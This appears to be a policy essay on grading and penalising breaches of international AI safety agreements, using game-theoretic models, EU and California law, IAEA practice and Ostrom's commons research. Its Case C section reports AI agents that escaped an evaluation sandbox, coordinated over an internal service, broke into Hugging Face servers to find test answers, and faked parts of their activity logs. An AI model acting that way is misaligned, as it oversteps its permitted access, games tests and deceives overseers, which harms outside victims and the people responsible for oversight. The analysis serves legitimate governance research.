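The size of a breach is hard to judge without something to compare it with. In case D, the inspectors waited 36 hours longer than the agreement allows, and the importance of that delay depends on the site. If each H100 chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, about 4,600 of them could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in 60 hours. A site with 500 chips would reach only about a tenth of the limit in that time. The same refusal could therefore cover an entire forbidden run at the larger site but not at the smaller one, although staff at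 either could use the time to erase records.

Intent and concealment often go together, but a party can hide an accidental breach or openly commit a deliberate one. Concealment does its own damage because once the other parties find one hidden training run, they have reason to doubt every earlier declaration by the party that hid it.

A party that says nothing about a breach has neither hidden it nor reported it, so the absence of concealment should not count as self-reporting. Credit for self-reporting encourages parties to look for their own mistakes. It should go only to a party that comes forward before others find the breach, and it should be limited so that a party can't break a rule on purpose and avoid the consequences by promptly reporting it.

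### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Case C follows real events, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes from the company's side. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It cut the agents off from the internet but left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, so that it could measure the agents' full ability. The agents got out through an internal service for installing software, which they also used as a message board. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

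The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, so the dispute about intent is about how careless the company was. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the service and OpenAI resumed the tests.

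OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner. It also says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. No such monitoring was running on these tests. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the system after studying the incident.

OpenAI's record on self-reporting is mixed, because it came forward quickly once it knew of its involvement, but Hugging Face, the victim, had known about the intrusion for days. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the attack the next day and made its involvement public on 21 July.

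Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined only the period from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. Most of the evidence of carelessness therefore comes from OpenAI itself. If an agreement grades breaches by the care a party took, its inspectors will need wider access than these investigators had.

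### Scales in law and practice

The European Union's AI Act grades the importance of duties and the gravity of breaches in separate steps. Article 99, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces in its July 2026 wording, sets three ceilings for fines on companies. In each case the higher of the two figures applies, except for smaller companies:

- 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, for prohibited AI practices
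- 3 per cent or €15 million, for breaches of most other duties on the list
- 1 per cent or €7.5 million, for giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

Below the ceiling, the authority sets the fine using ten criteria. They include the duration and consequences of the infringement, intent or negligence, the precautions the company had taken, and whether it reported the matter itself. The criteria do not explicitly mention reversibility or a record of earlier infringements, though an authority may consider any other aggravating factor. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act harmonises the criteria across the EU. But the Act does not assign them weights, so two national authorities could agree on every fact and still set very different fines.

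A separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 101*, covers providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It sets the same ceiling, 3 per cent or €15 million, for every infringement, including supplying false information and refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. The Commission may fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently.

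A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €100 million under Article 99 of the EU AI Act for misleading the authorities, or up to €300 million under Article 101. The higher ceiling is the better model for a safety agreement, because the parties cannot verify compliance with the core limits unless they can trust one another's information.

Article 101 does not mention repetition, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) partly addresses it. The European Commission has five years to impose a fine. If a provider continues or repeats the conduct, the five years begin only when the conduct stops, so a long series of small infringements does not expire one by one.

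The same regulation allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings, for instance by keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement. An AI agreement could copy this, so that the parties contain a danger at once and argue about the grade of the breach later.

California leaves more to the courts. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, penalises large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make certain false statements, fail to report a critical safety incident or fail to follow their own safety framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, makes the penalty "dependent upon the severity of the violation", up to $1 million per violation, but does not define severity. Amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10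 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue, which leaves little room to distinguish a grave violation from a slight one.

Under California's SB 53, the duty to report an incident depends heavily on its outcome. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four reportable categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois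 define reportable incidents in the same way.

Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face attack met every part of this test, partly because the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. On 10 August a state official told California legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold". METR's investigation, published later that month, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but does not settle whether the incident demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer can therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and arguably not have to report it to the state, because the damage was small.

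SB 53 also gives legal force to developers' own safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve such policies, all of which include some internal or external oversight of compliance. Companies have used this oversight to record their own departures from policy. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late, and judged that this and its other lapses had posed minimal risk. The disclosure resembles case A, except that Anthropic itself assessed how serious its missed deadline was.

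Outsiders may dispute whether a party departed from its commitment at all. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 over its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the violation and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous. Parties need to agree on what a commitment requires before they can grade a breach of it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, distinguishes failures from non-compliance. A failure is a lapse in a state's safeguards duties, such as not declaring an experiment. If the Board of Governors finds non-compliance, the IAEA statute requires the Board to report it to the UN Security Council and to call on the state to remedy it. The statute does not define non-compliance, so the Board decides case by case.

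In 2004 the IAEA Board expressed serious concern that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared experiments, but it did not find non-compliance. The quantities were small and South Korea had cooperated with the inspectors. In 2005 the Board found that Iran's many failures, after a long period of concealment, amounted to non-compliance. Size, repetition, concealment and cooperation can explain the difference, but the Board consists of governments, so political considerations may also have mattered.

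### Matrix, points and lists

The parties still need a way to turn these factors into a grade. In the examples below, the top grade is "material", a term the parties define for themselves.

A matrix combines the importance of the commitment with the gravity of the breach:

| Commitment | Low gravity | Medium gravity | High gravity | Very high gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Minor | Minor | Serious | Serious |
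| Verification duty | Minor | Serious | Serious | Material |
| Core limit | Minor | Serious | Material | Material |

A matrix is easy to read, and it allows for a minor breach of a core limit. But the assessors must reduce eight factors to a choice of column. In case C, they might choose medium gravity, which makes the breach serious, if they judge it by the damage to Hugging Face, or high gravity, which makes it material, if they judge it by what several hundred uncontrolled agents could have done. The rows can also mislead, because the breach by the party that left a data centre off its chip list for years can never be graded above serious, even if the party did so to hide a forbidden run.

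On a points scale, assessors score each factor and add up the scores. For example, each factor of gravity could score from 0 to 2, and the importance of the commitment could add 0, 2 or 4. A total of up to 6 points would make a breach minor, 7 to 13 serious, and 14 to 20 material.

| Factor | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D | Case E | Case F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of the commitment | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
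| Size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Duration | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Intent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Concealment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Harm or risk | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Irreversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repetition | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Failure to self-report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 10 |

Assessors who use the scale have to show their reasoning, but the totals look more exact than they are. Case C scores one point for duration if the breach began with the attack in July. If it began with the first signs in May, two points would be fair, and the total of 14 would make the breach material. A dispute over a starting date could therefore decide whether the other parties may end the agreement.

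Under a points system, a party can also offset one factor with another. Suppose the party in case E had announced its run from the first day. Its score would drop by the four points given for concealment and failure to self-report, and the new total of 13 would make the breach only serious. An announced run at a hundred times the limit would score no higher, because size adds at most two points. Yet openly defying the central limit comes close to repudiating the agreement.

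The parties could instead list specific breaches and assign each a grade. For example, they could agree that refusing inspectors for more than 24 hours is serious and for more than 72 hours material. A list gives parties the clearest warning and leaves a hostile majority little room to inflate a small breach. But a party that wants to obstruct an inspection may refuse inspectors for 71 hours to avoid the material grade. A list also misses events the drafters failed to foresee, as California's categories of reportable incidents did in July 2026.

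Combining these methods would avoid their worst faults. The parties could list the breaches they can foresee, let assessors raise or lower a listed grade by one step based on the factors of gravity, and use a matrix for unlisted breaches. The assessors would have to give reasons for each adjustment.

### Grades for the six cases

Case A is a minor breach. The declaration was nine days late but complete, and the delay gave the party little advantage unless it moved chips in the meantime. If the declaration had left chips out, the lateness would hardly matter, and the assessors would have to ask what the missing chips were being used for.

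Case B is also minor, and it may not be a breach. The engineers lost about 6 × 10^22 FLOP of work in the hardware fault and had to repeat it. If the agreement counts only the operations that shaped the final model, the run stayed within the limit at 9.8 × 10^23. Counting every operation is simpler for inspectors, because they can measure what the chips did without deciding which work was useful, but under that rule an honest developer with unreliable hardware will sometimes exceed the limit.

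Case C is a serious breach, near the top of that grade. The developer missed several warnings and its agents harmed an outsider, but nobody ordered the attack. Once the developer understood what had happened, it disclosed its role and halted part of its work. If it resumed the same tests without better controls and agents escaped again, the breach would be better described as material.

Case D is a serious breach at a site with thousands of chips, because the party deliberately refused entry and the inspectors can never recover what they would have seen. At a small site, a documented reason such as a fire could lower the grade to minor.

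Case E is a material breach. At the same assumed speed, a thousand H100s would need about five weeks for a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Hiding that many chips for that long must be deliberate, and the other parties cannot supervise a model they do not know exists.

Case F is serious, although each overrun would be minor by itself. Suppose a careful developer makes 20 runs a year close to the limit, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of ending slightly over it. It would average one overrun a year, and the chance of eight or more in a year would be about three in a million. Eight overruns are therefore strong evidence that the developer's controls are poor or that it is testing how much the other parties will tolerate.

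The calculation fails if the overruns share a cause. A single error in the software that counts operations could produce all eight. That would be a fair reason to grade the series as minor, provided the developer could not have noticed the error earlier, which is hard to believe after the second or third report.

### Intent against outcome

Many disputes about a grade will be over whether to give more weight to a party's intent or to the outcome. One method might grade a breach by intent alone, with carelessness as minor, recklessness as serious and deliberate breach as material. Another might grade it by harm alone, with no harm as minor, limited harm as serious and great harm as material.

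| Case | By intent alone | By outcome alone | All factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: late declaration | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| B: overrun after a restart | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| C: escaped agents | Minor, or serious if ignoring the warnings was reckless | Serious | Serious |
| D: inspectors refused | Material | Minor if nothing happened inside | Serious |
| E: hidden cluster | Material | Minor if the model harmed nobody | Material |
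| F: eight overruns | Minor | Minor | Serious |

Case E shows why outcome cannot be the main test. Parties limit training to prevent disasters. A hidden run with a one per cent chance of catastrophe will do no harm 99 times out of 100, and assessors who look only at harm will call it minor each of those times. Outcome also depends on luck. If thieves stole the model in case B and used it in a cyberattack, a grade based on outcome would rise sharply, although the engineers had done nothing different.

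Intent is a better guide to what a party will do next, but it is hard to prove because the evidence is usually in the party's own files. It is also a poor test for breaches by AI agents, because if a developer escapes a heavier grade whenever nobody ordered the breach, it gains by knowing less about what its agents are doing. The negligence standard in Article 101 reduces this problem, since a company can be negligent by failing to monitor its systems.

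In case F the two methods agree, and both are wrong. No single overrun was deliberate or harmful, and the evidence of danger is visible only over the whole year.

Ideally, assessors would grade a breach by the risk it created, judged on what the party knew or should have known at the time. But nobody can yet estimate that risk for AI with much confidence, so assessors will have to rely on facts they can establish, such as the size of the training run, the state of the developer's controls and whether the developer hid anything.

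## How heavy a consequence should be

The grades given to the six cases have no effect until the parties attach remedies to them. A remedy can be too light to prevent the next breach, or so heavy that one misread power meter ends an agreement even though every party complied. Economists have studied this balance since the 1980s through the theory of repeated games, the study of how self-interested parties keep a bargain that no court enforces.

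### Punishment without a culprit

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied cartels, whose members agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether another firm cheated or customers bought less. In their model, the firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

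The firms carry out the price war even though nobody has cheated. Each can work out that cheating would have been unprofitable for the others, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. But if they didn't respond to it, a firm could overproduce next time without risk. An outsider who sees occasional price wars may therefore be looking at a working cartel rather than one that keeps collapsing.

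States that monitor one another's data centres from outside would be in a similar position to firms that infer one another's conduct from prices. Power use and chip purchases are imperfect evidence of what a state did, so any scheme strict enough to deter cheating will sometimes punish a state that complied. A longer punishment gives firms less reason to cheat, but it wastes more of what they gain by cooperating (Levin, 2006, *Repeated Games II*, lecture notes).

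### A model with false alarms

A small model can quantify this trade-off. Suppose each party receives c in every period the agreement operates and nothing in other periods. A party that cheats once gains an extra g. The parties value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. Cheating triggers an alarm with probability p, and honest conduct triggers a false alarm with probability q. After an alarm, cooperation stops for T periods and then resumes.

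Let V be the value of the agreement to an honest party at the start of a cooperative period. The party receives c now. With probability 1 − q there is no alarm, and the next period is worth V again. With probability q there is one, and the party must wait T periods before it gets V back, which reduces the value to δ^T V. Therefore

V = c + δ[(1 − q)V + qδ^T V]

and solving for V gives

V = c / [1 − δ + qδ(1 − δ^T)].

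Green and Porter's equation for the value of a colluding firm has the same form, although their punishment lasts T − 1 periods.

Now suppose that the party considers cheating once. It gains g and raises the probability of punishment from q to p. A punishment begins in the next period and costs the difference between V and δ^T V, which is worth δ(1 − δ^T)V today. Honesty pays as long as

g ≤ (p − q)δ(1 − δ^T)V.

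The right-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. A longer punishment raises the factor 1 − δ^T but lowers V, because false alarms do more harm. The first effect is always stronger, so a longer punishment always deters more.

In this example, c = g = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.6 and q = 0.05. Cheating therefore gains a party as much as one period of cooperation, the monitors catch it 60% of the time, and an honest party faces a false alarm in 5% of periods.

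| Length of the punishment | Value of the agreement to an honest party (V) | Expected loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 9.6 | 0.47 |
| 2 periods | 9.2 | 0.87 |
| 3 periods | 8.9 | 1.20 |
| 10 periods | 7.7 | 2.49 |
| Cooperation never resumes | 6.9 | 3.41 |

Cheating gains a party 1, so a two-period punishment fails to deter it but a three-period punishment suffices. With three periods, the agreement is worth about 8.9 to an honest party, compared with 10 if there were no false alarms. If every alarm ended the agreement, it would be worth only 6.9. Among honest parties, it would last twenty periods on average and would more likely than not end within fourteen. Honest parties would gain nothing from the harsher punishment, because three periods already deter cheating.

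How long a punishment must last depends heavily on how tempting the breach is. With the other numbers unchanged, deterring a breach that gains the violator 0.3 takes one period of punishment, while deterring one that gains 3 takes eighteen. This is the simplest argument for a graded scheme. If the parties set a single length, it must be long enough to deter the most tempting breach, and an honest party then suffers the full punishment after every false alarm, even when the alleged breach was trivial.

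Better monitoring also shortens the punishment:

| Chance that cheating triggers an alarm (p) | Chance of a false alarm (q) | Shortest punishment that deters | V with that punishment | V if every alarm ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 periods | 9.2 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 3 periods | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 3 periods | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 4 periods | 7.6 | 5.3 |
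| 0.6 | 0.20 | 8 periods | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 8 periods | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | None deters | – | – |

When q rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the agreement loses almost half its value, partly because honest parties are punished more often and partly because each punishment must last longer. If q falls to 0.01, each punishment must still last three periods, but ending the agreement after any alarm becomes much less wasteful. The strongest argument against harsh penalties therefore weakens as inspectors become more reliable.

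The last row matters most for an AI agreement. If the monitors catch fewer than about 21 per cent of cheaters while false alarms stay at 5 per cent, even a permanent end to cooperation won't deter cheating. Below that detection rate, diplomats can't make up for weak inspections with a harsher penalty.

### Weak evidence and light penalties

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, found that, among schemes that treat all members alike, a cartel in Green and Porter's setting can do as well as possible without punishing more lightly when the evidence is weaker. It needs only two levels of output. After each price, the firms either start again on the best available terms or switch to the worst. Green and Porter had noted that firms could grade the punishment by letting the length of a price war depend on how far the price had fallen.

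The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's 1992 explanation. If firms punish less severely, they must punish after a wider range of prices to deter cheating, and the added prices are weaker evidence that a firm cheated rather than had bad luck.

Suppose that, in the model above, some alarms rest on strong evidence and others on weak. Cheating triggers a strong alarm 40 per cent of the time and a weak one 20 per cent of the time, while honest conduct triggers a strong alarm 1 per cent of the time and a weak one 4 per cent, so the totals are the same as before. If the parties punish only after strong alarms, they need four periods of punishment and the agreement is worth 9.7, compared with 8.9 if they punish for three periods after any alarm.

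A graded scheme should judge the severity of a breach separately from the strength of the evidence for it. A light remedy suits a proven breach that did little damage. If the parties have weak evidence of a secret training run, they should send inspectors before deciding on a penalty. A light penalty imposed on weak evidence would hurt an honest party for nothing and have little effect on a guilty one.

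Parties could also wait for evidence to accumulate before punishing. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a statistical test on one another's conduct and switch to permanent punishment only when the test rejects the hypothesis of honesty. One version keeps the probability of ever punishing an honest player below a chosen level, however long the game lasts. By comparison, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per period, an honest party has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in twenty periods.

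In exchange for this protection, this version deters only players who cheat in the same way throughout. Capitaine and his co-authors also offer a version that tests conduct in separate blocks of time and handles any pattern of cheating, but it has no overall limit on false punishment. An AI developer would probably not cheat at a steady rate. It might comply for two years and then cheat with one large run, leaving little time for evidence to build up.

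### Remedies that fall on one party

In Green and Porter's cartel, nobody can tell which firm to suspect, so the punishment is a price war that hurts every firm. Inspectors at A's data centre learn about A in particular, which permits a much less wasteful remedy. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, compares the two situations in a game between two partners. If the partners share a single measure of success, they can motivate each other only by destroying some of their joint gains, and patience does not remove this loss. If there is a separate signal about each partner, the one with the bad signal can compensate the other.

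With the numbers used here, a payment of about 1.8 after each alarm is enough to deter cheating. Cheating raises the probability of having to pay by 0.55, and 0.55 × 1.8 is roughly the gain of 1 from cheating. An honest party pays after one period in twenty, but it receives as much on average from the other party's false alarms, so the agreement keeps its full value of 10.

In Wolitzky's model, the partners end their cooperation permanently only if one of them refuses to pay. Both can see a refusal, so a false alarm never triggers the heaviest penalty. An AI agreement could apply the same rule with remedies other than payment. A party that the monitors suspect of a breach might have to accept extra inspections or give up some chips, and the others would consider heavier measures only if it refused.

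Withholding benefits from A while every party keeps to the safety limit works similarly but takes longer. If the others can withhold 40 per cent of what A gets from the agreement, they must do so for eleven periods instead of three to deter A. If they can withhold less than about 29 per cent, even withholding it forever is not enough. The share they can withhold may well be below that figure for a state that values the agreement mainly for its rivals' restraint.

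### Breaches that nobody can undo

In the model, a cheater gains once and then wants cooperation to resume. With the original numbers, even when the punishment is a permanent end to the agreement, a cheater's expected loss is only 3.4, so a party that expects to gain 5 from a single breach will go ahead. A secret training run could be worth that much if it gave its owner a lasting lead. The owner might then no longer need the others' cooperation, which would make the threat of losing it even less of a deterrent. If the run causes a catastrophe, there may be no later period in which to punish anyone.

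Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a breach of an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1 to each, and breaking out is worth 3.2 if the other country fails to respond in time. If the other country detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both return to racing. If it doesn't, it has no further chance to punish the breach.

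A 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter, because the expected payoff from breaking out is then about 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as from cooperating. But deterrence depends on both governments calculating correctly. A government that broke out anyway, perhaps because it overrated its chances, would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

More monitoring would make a breakout less likely to succeed, but each country will spend only so much on it. At the highest level of monitoring that both would accept in Gan's example, a breakout at the start of the pause still has about a 51 per cent chance of success. Lowering that chance to 10 per cent would take more than three times as much monitoring.

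The problem gets worse as the pause goes on, because computing capacity keeps growing and a secret programme needs less time to catch up with the leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but under six after two years. In the example, the burden of deterrence exceeds the value of cooperation after about 19 months. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and assumed that monitors never raise a false alarm, so the mechanism is more informative than the dates.

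Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two AI firms would keep to a safe pace without government involvement. Each firm earns more when it is ahead of its rival. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. If the risk is low, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing. At intermediate risk, the firms can keep each other to the safe pace by threatening to race forever after any departure.

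This is the harshest possible penalty, but it does the firms no harm because each sees exactly what the other does, so neither ever has to carry it out. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models for a fixed time before deployment. At intermediate risk, the threat then works only if that time is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build up a lead before its rival reacts. At high risk, the firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay, since neither wants to cause the disaster.

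By contrast, when Gan's model used the much higher risks from a published AI scenario instead of the example's assumed risks, the leading country preferred to stay paused even after catching its rival cheating, because a race was too dangerous. Its threat to restart was therefore not credible for the first six months of the pause. Fear of catastrophe can support or undermine an agreement, depending on whether it restrains the potential cheater as much as the party that has to respond.

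Neither model includes a graded scheme or false alarms. If the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes misread each other, a false alarm would eventually trigger the threatened permanent race. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists graduated sanctions among the rules that can change a game between humans and AI agents, but it does not model a race between developers.

Other work on AI agreements puts less weight on penalties. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when the first defector gains the smallest advantage in the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. Verification can provide that confidence without any penalty. Gan assumes instead that each country would like to break out even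 if it knew the other was complying. Nobody has settled which description fits the United States and China, and the answer may change with the government in office.

On either view, the parties should act before a breach becomes irreversible. A state that bars inspectors for 60 hours can still let them in, but it has already lowered the chance of catching a secret training run in time. Because the parties can still apply pressure at that point, they have a reason to attach heavier remedies to obstruction than its immediate harm would suggest.

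### A reason to stop at a small breach

In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler argued that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Penalties must rise with the offence so that an offender always has something to lose by going further, a principle economists call marginal deterrence.

Suppose the engineers in case B notice, shortly before their training run ends, that it has passed the limit. If any overrun ends the agreement, they gain nothing by stopping at four per cent over, and may as well continue to three times the limit and try to hide it. If a small overrun loses them three periods of cooperation and a large one ends the agreement, continuing adds about 3.5 to their expected loss, assuming the monitors catch 60 per cent of overruns of either size.

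A larger run may also be easier to detect, so equal penalties would still discourage it a little. But the parties can't rely on this, since a state that intends a large run will put more effort into hiding it.

Criminal courts can usually add years to a sentence, but the parties to a treaty soon reach the heaviest remedy the treaty itself offers, which is to end it. If they end it over a minor breach, they have nothing left to discourage a worse one.

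In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke argued that governments may be right to keep enforcement weak on purpose. In their main example, a government signing a trade agreement does not know how strongly its industries will later press for protection. If the penalties are very high, it may refuse to sign, or the agreement may collapse the first time the pressure becomes irresistible. Moderate penalties prevent routine cheating and let the agreement survive an occasional breach.

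The model above gives a similar result. Suppose the gain from cheating is usually 1 but in a rare year reaches 5. Even the threat of ending the agreement would not deter cheating in that year. Ending the agreement automatically would destroy it without preventing the breach, whereas a three-period punishment would let the parties resume the agreement afterwards.

This argument applies to only part of an AI agreement. The parties can tolerate an occasional late declaration, or even a postponed inspection, when a government is in trouble at home, but not an occasional secret training run if one such run might be catastrophic. Any exceptions should therefore apply only to the supporting duties, not to the core limits.

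### Compensation and deterrence

Under World Trade Organization rules, when a member fails to comply with a ruling, the wronged member may generally retaliate only up to the level of the harm it suffers. This limit keeps disputes from escalating, because each side knows the most it can lose.

The standard objection to limiting retaliation to the harm done is that a state can treat it as the price of continuing the breach. A government that gains more from an illegal tariff than its trading partner loses can accept the retaliation and keep the tariff. This is still unlawful under WTO rules, since retaliation is temporary and the duty to comply remains. But a finance ministry that compares the gain with the retaliation may not care that the tariff is illegal.

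For trade, the result may be tolerable. If a tariff is worth more to one state than it costs the other, and the other can rebalance the bargain, neither has much reason to leave the agreement. Tariffs are also public, so a state that imposes one can expect to face a consequence.

A remedy equal to the harm deters too little when training runs can be kept secret. Suppose a breach gives the cheater a gain of 1 and harms the others by 1. If a cheater is found in breach with probability p = 0.6 and a compliant party with probability q = 0.05, cheating raises the expected remedy by only 0.55, so it is still worthwhile even though the others recover their full loss whenever they catch the cheater. To deter cheating, the remedy must be at least 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, times the gain. This multiple grows as monitoring gets worse.

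Countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury, so they can't reach this multiple. Parties that want a deterrent remedy have to write it into the agreement.

Compensation still suits breaches whose cost somebody can estimate and pay. If a party turns inspectors away because of a scheduling error, it can pay for their second trip. But nobody could calculate the right compensation for a one per cent chance of losing control of an AI system, or pay it to the people outside the agreement who would share the danger. Letting a party pay for permission to commit such a breach, at any price, would defeat the purpose of the limit being breached.

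### Evidence from villages

The best-known evidence for graded penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had managed shared resources for more than a hundred years, including Swiss alpine meadows, Japanese village commons, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. She also studied communities that had failed or were struggling.

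The long-lived communities shared several features, which Ostrom called design principles, and the fifth was graduated sanctions. A user who broke a rule faced a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence. First penalties were often surprisingly low, but persistent offenders could face much heavier ones, and Japanese villages could eventually ostracise or banish them. Ostrom reasoned that a farmer may take water out of turn because a crop is dying. A small fine reminds him that others have noticed, while a large one may make him resent the whole system.

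*Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) models graded consequences as a penalty that rises with a user's number of past breaches. It argues that this works better than permanent punishment when monitoring is unreliable, because a single false alarm doesn't destroy cooperation.

That advantage depends on whether old breaches expire. Suppose that a party is expelled on its third alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent per period and no expiry, an honest party has a 58 per cent chance of being expelled within sixty periods. If only alarms from the last five periods count, the chance of three false ones in any given five periods is about 0.1 per cent, while a party that cheats in all five has a 68 per cent chance of three alarms. As in case F, these figures assume that the alarms don't share a cause.

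Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined 91 studies that tested Ostrom's principles, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They found the principles well supported overall and kept the one on graduated sanctions when they reformulated the list. But communities tend to adopt several principles together, so field studies can't easily isolate the effect of graduated sanctions. A community with patient, trusting members may also be able to rely on mild penalties because it has little cheating to deter.

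### Evidence from laboratories

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development against an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Although the experiment did not test sanctions, its results suggest a risk in penalties that slow the offender down. A party that loses chips or training time may comply for a while, but it also becomes the party with the most reason to cut corners.

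*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a large experiment on games in which players contribute to a common fund. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43 per cent improvement to a 44 per cent reduction, depending on the setting. The features of the game also interacted. For example, longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether groups could communicate. A scheme can therefore raise compliance and still leave the parties worse off, as in the model when every alarm ends the agreement.

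The most direct test is by van Klingeren and Buskens (2024), in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants could overuse a shared resource and sanction one another. The experiment compared a strict rule with a graduated one, under which the severity of a penalty depended on the offender's history. Graduated sanctions did better in the long term. The results only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when participants choose the type themselves.

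An older experiment suggests that the best severity depends on how likely cooperation is. *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013) reports on groups of five who played a snowdrift game, named after drivers who each hope that someone else will clear the road. When conditions favoured cooperation, mild punishment worked as well as severe punishment at getting defectors to cooperate, and everyone kept more money because the fines were lower. When conditions made cooperation very unlikely, only severe punishment got defectors to cooperate, and it also raised average earnings.

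### From villagers to rival states

A small fine can work among villagers who share an irrigation canal because they deal with one another every season for the rest of their lives, and few families can afford to leave. The pause in Gan's example, by contrast, lasts 36 months. If inspectors report once a year, that is three periods, and the punishment that sufficed in the model would last for all three. States can also leave an agreement more easily than farmers can leave a village.

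The damage is different too. A farmer who takes too much water harms one season's crop, and a participant in an experiment loses a small sum and cannot end the game for everybody. These studies therefore provide little evidence about how to deter a single secret run, and the parties have to rely on untested models such as Gan's for that.

Ostrom's case studies of communities that share a resource, and the experiment by van Klingeren and Buskens, favour graduated penalties. But two governments that suspect each other of preparing a breakout may be closer to the adverse conditions in which only severe punishment worked in the laboratory. A graded scheme for rival states therefore needs a heavier top penalty than most such communities would use, and each state must believe the others will apply it.

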